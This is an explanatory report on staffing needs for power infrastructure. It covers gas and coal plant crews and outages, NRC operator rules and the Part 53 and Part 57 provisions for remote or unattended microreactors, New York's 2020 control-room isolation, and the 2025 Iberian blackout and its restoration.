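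Dominion Energy's Rosemary station, the plant with six technicians for one post, is a small combined-cycle plant that mostly serves summer peaks. In 2013 it cut its staff from 15 to 13 by leaving two vacancies unfilled. Until then, two technicians had worked every shift. Combined Cycle Journal (CCJ) reports that the labor budget fell by 13%, in proportion to the staff, and that overtime also fell slightly.

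Rosemary's one-person shifts are weaker evidence for small crews than they seem, because the plant isn't running for most of those shifts. Outside the summer, the station gets four hours' notice when the grid needs its power, and a second person comes in and stays until the plant shuts down. Safety rules bar a lone technician from the riskier jobs, such as transferring chemicals between tanks, and much of the upkeep therefore has to wait for the day crew.

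Larger gas plants need fewer people per megawatt than Rosemary. In 2024, CPS Energy bought three in Texas that had 66 employees in total, according to Power Technology. The figure in the company's announcement, CPS Energy (2024), is about 65 "operations employees", so the total probably excludes visiting contractors.

| Plants | Capacity | People counted | People per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston station with eight turbines | 384 MW | 4 on site | 1.0 |
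| Houston fleet in 2022, with roving crews and control room | 1,440 MW | about 35 (estimate) | 2.4 |
| Three Texas gas plants bought by CPS Energy | 1,710 MW | 66 | 3.9 |
| Rosemary | 150 to 200 MW (estimate from its turbine models) | 13 | 7 to 9 |

Even the three Texas plants have few employees per megawatt compared with a data center. The example campus with 100 MW of IT power has 74 workers. With cooling and losses it might draw 130 MW, which would take only about five power plant employees to supply. NRG plans a 1.2-gigawatt combined-cycle plant in Texas for a data center expected to draw 1 gigawatt, according to POWER (2026). At the same ratio, the plant would have about 46 employees. It will be able to run disconnected from the grid, and the data center would then have no outside supply if the plant failed.

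A coal plant needs a larger crew because its fuel is solid. A 500 MW unit that turns 35% of the coal's heat into electricity burns roughly 5,000 tonnes a day and leaves several hundred tonnes of ash. Workers unload the trains, push coal around the yard with bulldozers, and maintain the conveyors and the mills that grind the coal to powder. Others remove the ash and maintain the equipment that cleans the exhaust. A coal plant stores weeks of fuel on site, which few gas plants do, but it can use that fuel only while people and machines keep moving it.

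### The crews that come for planned outages

Most heavy work on a gas turbine happens during planned outages, which owners schedule by running time. A GE manual, *Inspection and Maintenance*, describes three inspections that require taking the turbine apart: one of the burners, one of the parts in the hot gas path, and a major inspection of the whole machine. TWI's *What are the factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines* gives typical intervals of 8,000 hours for the burners and 24,000 for the parts in the hot gas path.

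Two Pennsylvania plants, Patriot and Liberty, give an idea of the work involved. Mike Straubmuller of Cogentrix, which operates them, describes in an article for POWER the outages on all four of their gas turbines in 2020 and 2021. Contractors and staff inspected the hot parts of three turbines and exchanged the rotor of the fourth. They also put up scaffolding, worked on valves and repaired high-pressure pipes. The plants share an engineer, a safety manager and the head of the storeroom. They also share a resident engineer from Siemens Energy, the turbines' manufacturer, who would not be included in a count of Cogentrix's employees.

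Suppose an outage brings in 50 contractors, a made-up number, for four weeks of 60 hours each. That is 12,000 hours, or 6.7 people working full time for a year. If it happens every three years, it adds about 2.2 FTE per turbine. A plant with two such turbines would need four or five FTE on top of its permanent staff, which averages 22 employees at the three Texas plants. GE Vernova claims that leaving the rotor in place during a major inspection can avoid 30 to 40% of the labor spent removing components.

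A plant can make up for a shortage of staff hours more easily than a shortage of skill. According to EPRI, the power industry's research institute, several American utilities developed their own outage methods for the GE 7EA, one of the turbine models at Rosemary, because outside companies had too few qualified people. Frequent starts also increase maintenance, and some companies now send specialists from plant to plant because the regular staff have no time for it, according to POWER's *Rapid Cycling*.

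The Houston stations can move much of this labor elsewhere because an LM6000 is small enough for a crew to lift out and replace with a spare while the old engine goes to a workshop. PROENERGY has a workshop in Houston and promises in *Depot Services* to complete a major overhaul in 120 days or less. The workshop's mechanics aren't included in any station's headcount, although four people could hardly keep eight turbines running without them.

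### How long a turbine could run before its first inspection

Owners don't count only hours of running. Starts wear out a turbine as well, and so does peak operation, in which it burns hotter than usual to produce extra power. If each start counts as *k* extra hours, a turbine that runs *h* hours and starts *s* times a year reaches an inspection interval of *H* hours after

*H* ÷ (*h* + *k* × *s*) years.

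A turbine that runs nonstop reaches 8,000 hours in 11 months. Under GE's guidelines, as Williams describes them, each hour at peak output counts as two, so a turbine running nonstop at peak would be due for its first inspection after five and a half months. GE offers intervals of up to 32,000 hours or 1,250 starts for one large model, the 501F. The hour limit would allow over three and a half years of continuous running.

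A Houston turbine ran the equivalent of about 1,125 hours at full power in 2024 and started 220 times. Assuming each start counts as ten hours, the turbine reaches 8,000 hours after 2.4 years. These intervals are for large industrial turbines. A jet-derived engine such as the LM6000 has its own schedule, which includes borescope inspections between larger inspections.

A turbine can keep running when an inspection is overdue. Combined Cycle Journal's *Western Turbine Users (WTUI)* describes an LM2500, another jet-derived engine, with no maintenance or inspection records after 50,000 hours of service, the equivalent of more than five and a half years of continuous running. Three compressor blades had broken off and damaged others downstream, and many more had cracks. The engine may have had inspections that nobody recorded.

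Smaller faults would probably stop an unattended turbine long before that. Liberty set a record for its class of turbine with 206 days of continuous operation, and it had a full crew and could call on an engineer from the manufacturer. A turbine with nobody to fix a leak or change a filter would be unlikely to run that long. A station with eight small turbines would at least lose them one at a time, while a single fault at Liberty can shut down half the plant.

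All eight turbines would stop at once if the gas supply stopped. One Houston station, Braes Bayou, gets its gas from the Kinder Morgan Tejas pipeline, according to GreenTech Lead's *WattBridge Energy starts operations of 288-MW Braes Bayou project*. The Mark One station burns gas from ConocoPhillips, delivered through Enbridge pipelines, according to Mining Connection. Compressor stations push gas through pipelines like these, and many use gas turbines that need the same inspections as those in a power plant. Pipeline companies also need crews to look for leaks and operators to watch the pressure day and night.

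## Nuclear plants: the largest crews and the new rules on remote operation

A large American nuclear station employs several hundred people per reactor. Only a few of them run the reactor at any moment, and the others guard it, maintain it, check its radiation levels and train the crews. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, sets minimum numbers for some of these jobs. It has begun to loosen its staffing rules for reactors that can stay safe without human action.

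Suppose a station has two reactors of 1,000 MW each and 1,000 employees. The breakdown is made up to show the proportions.

| Group | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 110 | Run the control room, make rounds, work valves and pumps |
| Maintenance | 270 | Repair and test machinery, wiring and instruments |
| Engineering | 130 | Analyze faults, plan changes, manage the fuel |
| Radiation protection and chemistry | 90 | Measure doses, clear work areas, treat the water |
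| Security | 200 | Guard the site and control who gets in |
| Training | 50 | Teach and test the crews, run the simulator |
| Management, planning and stores | 150 | Schedule work, buy and stock parts |

This comes to 50 people per 100 MW, about 13 times the figure for the three Texas gas plants that CPS Energy bought.

Each reactor also stops every 18 to 24 months so that crews can replace part of its fuel. If 1,000 contractors each work four 60-hour weeks, they work 240,000 hours in total, or about 134 FTE. With two reactors on an 18-month cycle, the station has four such outages every three years, which adds roughly 180 FTE on top of its permanent staff.

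### The posts that the law fixes

In 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring a senior operator in the control room at all times except when the reactor was shut down and cold. A senior operator may direct other operators as well as work the controls. A 1983 rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 50.54(m), set a minimum number of licensed operators for every shift, according to the NRC. The minimums for stations with one or two reactors are as follows.

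| Reactors running | One reactor | Two reactors, one control room | Two reactors, two control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 senior, 1 operator | 1 senior, 2 operators | 1 senior, 2 operators |
| One | 2 senior, 2 operators | 2 senior, 3 operators | 2 senior, 3 operators |
| Two | not applicable | 2 senior, 3 operators | 3 senior, 4 operators |

With one control room, the example station has to fill five posts around the clock, which takes 25 people. A second control room would add two posts and ten people. Real stations license more operators than these totals because crews regularly come off the shift roster for training and exams.

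The law requires more guards than operators. A large plant must have at least ten armed responders on site at all times, which takes about 50 employees. For most other jobs, federal rules regulate training but not headcount. FindLaw's copy of the training rule lists electrical and mechanical maintenance staff, instrument technicians and the shift technical advisor, an engineer who supports the operators. If the NRC abolished the operator minimum, the example station could therefore cut at most a few dozen of its 1,000 jobs.

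### What a reactor does if nobody acts

A reactor running steadily doesn't need anyone to touch the controls from minute to minute. If a pump or the grid connection fails, sensors detect the change and the protection system drops the control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. It does this whether or not anyone is in the control room.

The fuel stays hot, however, because the radioactive material that fission has left behind keeps decaying. A common approximation for this decay heat is

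*P* ÷ *P*₀ ≈ 0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)],

where *P*₀ is the heat output before the shutdown, *t* is the time since then and *T* is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. A 1,000 MW reactor produces about 3,000 MW of heat, since roughly two thirds of the heat never becomes electricity. The table assumes that it had run for 18 months. The last column shows how much cold water would boil away in a day at that heat output if boiling were the only cooling.

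| Time since shutdown | Decay heat | Water boiled off per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 MW | 1,100 tonnes |
| 1 day | 15 MW | 490 tonnes |
| 1 week | 8 MW | 270 tonnes |
| 1 month | 5 MW | 150 tonnes |
| 1 year | 1 MW | 35 tonnes |

Normally pumps carry this heat to a river, the sea or a cooling tower. If the grid fails, diesel generators start automatically and power the pumps. Plants typically keep about a week of diesel on site, after which somebody has to bring more. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami flooded most of the generators and three cores melted. Some newer large reactors can cool themselves for three days without pumps or operators, using water from a tank above the reactor, but then somebody has to refill the tank.

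Very small reactors are much easier to cool. A day after shutdown, a reactor a thousandth as large, with about 1 MW of electrical output, gives off only 15 kilowatts of heat. With a suitable design, the surrounding air can carry that away indefinitely, so nobody has to bring water or diesel.

Such a reactor could be safe without people but might not keep producing power, since the shutdown that protects the public also stops the supply of electricity. Large reactors don't restart themselves, because operators first have to find out what caused the shutdown. If each reactor in a fleet shut down once a year on average and nobody restarted any of them, half the fleet would have stopped after ln 2 years, or about eight months, by the decay model used for GPUs and wind turbines. After 18 months, 22% would still be running, and they would soon need fuel.

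This estimate is probably too generous for today's large reactors. In the most common American type, operators gradually dilute the boric acid in the cooling water as the fuel burns up, and if they stopped, the reactor would slowly lose power. Regular staff also catch many faults before they cause a shutdown.

### Three operators for twelve NuScale modules

The 1983 table stops at three reactors, so it did not cover the plants of NuScale, an American company that combines many small reactors, called modules, in one plant. The NRC could already grant exemptions from the table, and *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) explained how to judge the requests. NuScale argued that its modules cool themselves without pumps or operator action, and it tested crews on a simulator of the shared control room. The NRC eventually accepted a crew of three licensed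 operators for up to twelve modules, with no shift technical advisor.

NuScale's crew is small for twelve reactors, but not for the 600 MW they produce at 50 MW each. Filling its three posts takes 15 people, or 2.5 per 100 MW. A conventional station with two 1,000 MW reactors and a shared control room can meet the legal minimum with 1.25 people per 100 MW. NuScale's approval mainly keeps small reactors from needing far more operators per megawatt than large ones.

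By the same arithmetic, microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, would need far more people per megawatt if each had its own operators. One round-the-clock post at each 1 MW reactor would take 500 people per 100 MW. If one operator could watch 100 of these reactors remotely, the figure would fall to five. Developers of the smallest reactors therefore have a strong reason to want remote operation.

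### Part 53 and its five conditions

Part 53 is the NRC's new licensing route for reactors of any type or size. The NRC published the rule on 30 March 2026 (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026), and it took effect 30 days later, on 29 April (NRC, 2026). Developers can still choose the older routes.

Part 53 divides plants into two classes. At a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", the plant handles accidents without human help. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". To qualify for the first class, a design must meet five conditions, which stand in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, part of the government's online edition of the federal regulations:

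1. The plant meets its safety criteria "without reliance upon human action for credited event mitigation". Mitigation means limiting the harm from an accident, and credited actions are those that the safety case counts on.
2. A risk assessment shows that the plant meets the limits for each accident it covers "without reliance on human actions to achieve acceptable event mitigation".
3. An analysis of who or what does each job shows that "functions required for safety are not reliant upon credited human action".
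4. The plant relies only on safety features that "credible human errors of commission or omission" can't disable. They also can't "credibly require manual human operation in response to equipment failures".
5. The accident studies "do not identify important human actions needed to ensure appropriate defense in depth", meaning several independent layers of protection.

The fourth condition is the most demanding. A pump that starts by itself does not meet it if a technician could leave the pump's valve closed after a repair, or if someone would have to open the valve by hand when the valve's motor failed. The condition favors designs that shed heat through their walls over designs with better automation.

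None of the five conditions concerns electricity. A reactor that shut down every week and waited for a mechanic could meet all of them.

Self-reliant plants still need operators, but of a new kind, the "generally licensed reactor operator". Part 53 requires enough of them to "continually monitor the operations of fueled reactors" and to have someone responsible at all times, according to eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. They need live data from the reactor, a way to send staff out promptly, and the means of "immediately initiating a reactor shutdown from their location". The wording doesn't require that location to be at the plant, so it could allow a distant control room.

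The company must also explain who will handle maintenance, chemistry, firefighting, security and emergency response, and how an engineer will be available to the operators on shift. The NRC approves the whole staffing plan, and the company must maintain that staffing as long as there is fuel in the reactor, according to the eCFR. A self-reliant plant can have a small crew under Part 53, but someone must be in charge whenever it runs.

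### Part 57 and sites "without personnel on site"

Part 57 would go further for the smallest reactors. The NRC published the draft, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), on 1 May 2026. The text sets no size limit, but NRC chairman Ho Nieh described it as meant for reactors of 100 MW or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework* (2026). That is less than the roughly 130 MW the example data center might draw in total.

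Part 57 would drop the table of required operator numbers, which the NRC considers unsuitable for most microreactors, and let each company justify its own staffing with studies of the work. The NRC would have to approve the staffing plan and any later change to it. Applicants could propose features "for monitoring and operating a nuclear reactor from outside the site boundary" and "autonomous performance of operations and safety functions". One licensed operator might oversee a fleet of reactors, according to POWER.

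As in Part 53, plants fall into two classes. A plant is "operator-independent" if it can stay within the criterion for radiation dose without any action by its operators. Otherwise it is "operator-dependent", and the NRC licenses each operator individually. Operators at operator-independent plants would work under a general license, which takes effect without an application. Their employer would train and examine them in programs that the NRC inspects, and report their names once a year. They wouldn't need the medical examination that other reactor operators must pass.

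The NRC still wants operators to be able to shut down the reactor immediately by hand. They could also depart from the license conditions in an emergency, because the agency admits that it "cannot predict every possible scenario". This is a good argument for keeping a person involved, but it is a problem for remote operation, because a distant operator's instruments may not show what is wrong in an unforeseen event. The NRC also expects that operators at some plants may go very long periods without needing to work the controls, so companies would need programs to keep them competent.

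Part 57 would also allow a reactor's output to follow demand automatically, which the older rules forbid. Automated controls or protective features could keep the reactor within safe limits, or an operator could watch and step in. This would matter to a data center with its own reactor, because the data center's power use can change quickly when a large training job starts or stops.

A provision on fuel inventories shows that the NRC expects some plants to have nobody on site. Many microreactors will use uranium enriched more highly than the fuel in today's large plants. Facilities "without personnel on site" would have to conduct a physical inventory of that fuel at least every six months, instead of the usual 12. Such a plant would probably need two visits a year even if nothing broke.

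The drug-testing rules would change too. Random tests don't work well with three or four employees, who can easily work out whose turn is next, so small plants would have to share a testing pool with other companies. The NRC also worries about groupthink in small, isolated crews. It suggests that people elsewhere could watch by video for signs of impairment.

President Trump's executive order on nuclear regulation set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. On 22 November, Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) still called Part 57 a proposal. The NRC published two reactor-related notices the next day, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), but neither was the final Part 57. The agency appears to have missed the deadline. It had also published the draft rule more than two months after the order's deadline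 for the draft.

### If the link fails or an intruder arrives

The NRC specifically asked for public comment on remote and autonomous operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026).

Losing the connection to the control room wouldn't by itself endanger the public, because an operator-independent reactor by definition stays within the dose criterion without commands. But the operator could no longer watch the reactor or shut it down. The developer could program it to shut itself down after a set time without contact, but then any network failure longer than that would also stop it from producing power. A link that works 99.9% of the time is down for 8.8 hours a year. Two such links would both be down for only 32 seconds a year if their failures were independent, but many sites can easily come to depend on one satellite service,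 as Enercon's wind turbines did.

Cyberattacks are harder to rule out. The fourth condition in Part 53 covers human errors, but an attacker would deliberately choose the worst commands and might also falsify the readings. In Part 57, the NRC bases the security program on the possible consequences, so a reactor that can't release much radiation would need less protection. This is reasonable for public safety but less reassuring for a customer, because an intruder in a shared control room could switch off a whole fleet without exceeding any dose limit.

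An empty site also has nobody to stop a thief or saboteur. Last Energy, which is building a 20 MW design, puts the reactor's main systems inside a sealed, 1,000-ton steel containment, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026). That would delay an intruder for a long time, but it doesn't protect the cables outside or the connection to the customer. Some early microreactors will avoid the problem because they will be on military bases, which already have guards and fire crews. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion for these reactors in August.

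The NRC would let companies coordinate emergency response from offices elsewhere, and the people directing it remotely would fall under the same fitness-for-duty rules as those on site. This works if the reactor stays safe until a crew arrives. A small reactor that cools itself may well give a crew days to get there, whereas the Sydney data center had less than three hours. But a fire in the switchgear beside the reactor would need a faster response, and at a remote site the nearest fire brigade could be far away.

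All of this depends on how critically the NRC checks a company's claim that its reactor needs no operators. The agency has lost staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Under a rule due to take effect in February 2027, the agency's outside safety committee will no longer review physical security or emergency response outside the plant, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC says the change will let the committee concentrate on new and important safety questions.

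### Seven microreactors, none of them running unattended

By late November 2026, seven new American microreactor designs had reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, according to Freedom Bunker.

| Reactor | Developer | First criticality in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore | Los Alamos National Laboratory | April to May |
| Mark-0 | Antares | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June |
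| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June |
| Critical Test Reactor | Aalo Atomics | 4 July |
| Groves-1 | Oklo | 5 August |
| eVinci, at one-fifth scale | Westinghouse | 24 August |

These were physics tests, and none of the seven has yet supplied sustained power. Antares has taken Mark-0 apart to make room for its successor. The tests are no evidence for remote operation, because reaching criticality at low power shows little about how long a plant can run between repairs. The private developers also work under authorization from the Department of Energy, so their tests didn't have to meet the NRC's staffing rules.

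Oklo's Groves-1, in Texas, is still in use. The Department of Energy cleared it for unrestricted operation in November, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). During a recent startup, operators wore glasses that recorded where they looked, to help Oklo improve its displays (Oklo, 2026). Oklo also plans to use the site to train staff for future reactors. It doesn't say how many operators Groves-1 has, and there seems to be no public crew figure for any of the other six.

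Microreactor developers plan longer tests next. Radiant's 1 MW Kaleidos has arrived at Idaho National Laboratory, where the company plans to work up to the equivalent of 60 days at full power. Antares intends to run Mark-1 at full electrical power for six months in 2027. *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration* (Patel, 2026) describes a plan by Aalo and the data center company Crusoe to pair a reactor with an AI data center that same year. If the companies publish how often somebody had to enter the plant or restart the reactor, these tests could give the first useful estimate of how long a microreactor can produce power without human intervention.

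## Grid control rooms: New York in 2020 and the Iberian blackout of 2025

Small control-room crews run the grid that connects power plants to data centers. Automatic equipment handles anything that must happen within seconds, and much larger field crews maintain the lines and substations. In spring 2020, New York's grid operators lived next to their control rooms for eight weeks, so there is an unusually exact count of the people who did the job. On 28 April 2025, the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, too fast for anyone in a control room to stop it, and hundreds of people worked until the next morning to restore power.

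### From relays to five-minute dispatch

All the large generators on an ordinary grid turn in step, at a frequency of 60 cycles per second (hertz, Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When a power plant fails, the remaining generators slow slightly under the extra load. A falling frequency is therefore a sign that power is short, and it can be measured anywhere on the grid. Several layers of automation respond before an operator has to.

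| Time scale | What acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Protective relays | Detect a short circuit or abnormal voltage and open breakers |
| Seconds | Governors | Adjust the steam, gas or water that reaches each turbine as the frequency changes |
| Every few seconds | Automatic generation control | Sends corrections from the control room to selected plants |
| Every five minutes | Market dispatch | Calculates the cheapest way to meet demand and sends each plant a new target |
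| Minutes to months | Operators | Switch lines, approve outages and give emergency orders |

Relays can also put a line back into service. Many short circuits, such as those caused by lightning, last only a moment, so the relay opens the breaker, waits briefly and closes it again, though this sometimes fails. *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes a high-voltage line that tripped completely after automatic reclosing failed on one of its three phases.

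A governor needs no message from the control room, because it responds to the frequency at its own plant. The extra output is roughly

*P* × (Δ*f* ÷ *f*) ÷ *R*,

where *P* is the plant's capacity, *f* the normal frequency, Δ*f* the drop and *R* a setting called droop, often about 5%. If the frequency falls from 50 to 49.9 Hz, a 500 MW plant adds 500 × 0.002 ÷ 0.05 = 20 MW.

Governors stop a fall in frequency but leave the frequency slightly low. Automatic generation control then brings it back to normal and returns the flows between neighboring grids to their schedules. Some of the eight power companies and grid operators that FERC (2017) studied keep a separate program to calculate these corrections if their main control system fails.

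### What operators decide

Most of the operators' work is preparing for possible failures. In New York their software shows tens of thousands of data points that update every six seconds, according to Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*. Jon Sawyer, who manages the control room, told the magazine that operators look for abnormal patterns and keep a plan ready for "the next worst thing that could happen".

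Engineers have turned this habit into the N-1 rule, under which a grid of *N* parts must keep working if it loses any one of them. Suppose three equal lines each carry 100 MW into a city and can safely carry up to 140 MW. If one line trips, its share moves at once to the other two, which then carry 150 MW each. Together they can safely carry only 280 MW, so operators have to take 20 MW off them. They can order a plant inside the city to produce 20 MW more and one outside to produce 20 MW less, or they can shed 20 MW by cutting off customers.

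If nobody acts, the two lines overheat and sag. Once one of them trips, the last line has to carry 300 MW and trips too, and a shortage of 20 MW has become a blackout of 300. The N-1 rule therefore requires operators to limit the flow in advance. With *n* equal lines that can each carry *c*, the limit is

(*n* − 1) × *c* = 2 × 140 = 280 MW.

After one line trips, the same formula gives a limit of 140 MW for the remaining two, so operators have to move another 140 MW before the grid is secure again. The same limit applies if the owner wants to take one line out for maintenance, so the operator has to find another source for everything above 140 MW or refuse the outage.

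On a real grid, software continuously checks the effects of possible failures. A grid with a total of 2,000 lines, transformers and generators has 2,000 single failures to test but about two million pairs of failures, which is one reason the usual rule covers only one failure at a time. Researchers are also training software to choose the remedies, but in a control room like New York's an operator gives the order.

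### Thirty-seven people in two camps

The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), a nonprofit, runs the state's grid and electricity markets. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, it asked control-room staff to live at work. NYISO's *Grid Operators Isolated but Unified in Keeping New York Lights On* (2020) lists the 37 volunteers: 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two café workers. They lived in camping trailers at the main control center near Albany and at a backup center 15 miles away.

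They moved in on 23 March and stayed for eight weeks, according to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026). One site ran the day shift and the other the night shift, so an infection at one couldn't easily reach the other. A maintenance worker disinfected the control room after every shift, and each operator had their own telephone handset. They ate frozen meals for the first few days, until the caterers could get fresh food.

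Each 12-hour shift had seven operators. Seven posts need 7 × 168 = 1,176 hours of work a week, or

1,176 ÷ 31 ≈ 38 hours per operator.

With 31 operators covering seven posts around the clock, each would work an ordinary week. Seven posts normally need 35 employees, at five per post, so the crew was only slightly smaller than usual. NYISO had isolated its operators but hadn't tested how few it needed. For a few weeks, 14 operators could have filled both shifts by working 12 hours every day, but a single case of COVID-19 would then have left a post empty.

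Demand was also low, peaking at around 15,000 MW, or about 2,100 MW for each operator on duty. Scott Heinbach, one of the operators, said they had never seen such low loads during the day. Low demand made balancing easier, but it pushed voltages up, and the operators had to spend more time keeping them within limits. Spain's operators faced the same problem in 2025, and it ended in a blackout.

Seven operators can oversee a whole state's grid because they mostly give instructions to other people. NYISO directs the companies that own the plants and lines, and the 37 do not include those companies' control room staff and field crews. The camps also depended on deliveries of food and other supplies. New York's experience shows that about 30 trained people can coordinate a large grid for two months in fairly quiet conditions. Replacing them would be harder than housing them, because the job takes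 months of training. E&E News reports that PJM, another American grid operator, was planning to house its operators on site if necessary.

### How the Iberian grid collapsed

A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout of 28 April 2025 and published its final report in March 2026. The panel's two leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout didn't affect, but its members included one expert each from the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

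The panel found that high voltage caused the blackout, the first time this had happened in Europe. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Generators and shunt reactors (large coils, not nuclear reactors) can absorb reactive power.

In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by cutting Spain's exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. The times below come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's report.

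| Time on 28 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First swings |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second swings |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, 928 MW |
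| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, and more plants disconnected. Altogether Spain lost over 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds.

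In Spain, as in Sydney, one voltage problem hit many machines at once, and a rule that covers one failure at a time offers little protection against that. The amount of lost generation doesn't explain the collapse. In May 2021, a human error at a Polish substation disconnected ten generating units, a loss of 3,322 MW, according to ACER's *Final Report on the local power grid incident in Rogowiec (Poland) substation*. Europe's grid could replace the missing power, and the incident stayed below the blackout level on the European scale.

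### Automatic trips and manual switches

Many wind and solar plants made the rise in voltage worse while they were still running. They operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If a plant that produces 500 MW and absorbs 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) cuts its output to 400 MW, it absorbs only 80 megavars, and the 20 it no longer absorbs push the voltage up. The output of large renewable plants fell by about 500 MW shortly after 12:32, before the first big trip.

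Other plants disconnected too early. Relays at some of them tripped at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or tripped instantly on a spike that might have passed. Even correct settings left little margin. Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts, compared with a normal limit of 420 elsewhere in Europe, and some plants were required to stay connected only up to 435.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed but didn't help. It disconnects customers when the frequency drops, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. But lines that serve fewer customers carry less power, which tends to raise their voltage. Load shedding can also disconnect rooftop solar panels along with the houses they are on.

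Operators still had some disconnected shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Operators had disconnected some reactors during the swings, when the voltage was temporarily low. They had to reconnect each one by hand, and only 57 seconds passed between the start of the voltage rise and the trip near Granada.

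In the ten calm minutes before that, the operators saw nothing on their screens that required every reactor at once, so it would be unfair to call them inattentive. By 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts. The operators also couldn't see in real time how far the reactive power that generators supplied fell short of what the grid needed, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026).

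The panel wants automatic control of shunt reactors, and its simulations show that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. This is a strong case for automating reactor control but a weaker one for automation in general, because the relays that disconnected the power plants were also automatic. Engineers had set them to protect individual plants, and nobody had checked well enough what they would do together.

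Spain's large utilities blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, says it ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the kind that turns in step with the grid, and had ignored earlier warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). The panel found that more rotating mass would not have kept Spain in step with Europe. That answers only part of her argument, because synchronous plants can also control voltage. But her members have their own failures to explain. Several large conventional generators supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. (pv magazine reports this as less than 75% of the required amount, but the panel's slides describe a share of time.)

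The panel didn't assign legal responsibility. A new voltage control service is already in operation, according to Red Eléctrica (2026).

### Starting a grid with no power

Most large power plants can't start without electricity from outside, because they need it for pumps, fans and controls. A black-start plant can. It is often a hydroelectric station, where a battery or a small diesel generator is enough to open the gates and get the first turbine going. Operators then rebuild the grid in roughly these steps:

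1. They open breakers to divide the dead grid into sections.
2. The black-start plant starts and powers a line to a nearby substation.
3. A distribution company connects a small group of customers, because the plant needs a steady load.
4. The line delivers power to a larger plant, which starts in turn.
5. More plants and customers join until the section is a stable "island".
6. Operators match the frequency and voltage of two islands and close the breaker between them.

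The third step is delicate. By the governor formula, a 250 MW plant that takes on 25 MW of customers settles at a frequency lower by

0.05 × 50 × 25 ÷ 250 = 0.25 Hz,

and it dips further before the gates have opened. On a grid with a thousand times the capacity, nobody would notice the same 25 MW. If operators connect too much at once, the plant trips and they start again from nothing.

According to Ortiz Noval's *Zero power on the grid. Now what?*, e-distribución, the distribution company owned by the utility Endesa, had 10.6 million customers without power. At first Red Eléctrica allowed it to connect only 25 or 50 MW of demand at a time. At 50 MW per step, an area that needs 5,000 MW takes 100 steps, although the steps can get larger as the island grows.

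Spain also had help from its neighbors. The Hernani substation near the French border had power from France at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). Portugal's grid connects to the rest of Europe only through Spain, so it depended at first on two black-start plants, Castelo do Bode and Tapada do Outeiro. The requests to start them went out at 12:35 and 12:43, according to PAC World. Both plants initially failed to start. According to ENTSO-E (2025), they succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26.

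| Time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:43 | First Spanish substation has power from France |
| 13:04 | The link to Morocco is working |
| 14:00 | 1% of e-distribución's customers have power |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants are running |
| 18:36 | First line between Spain and Portugal is working |
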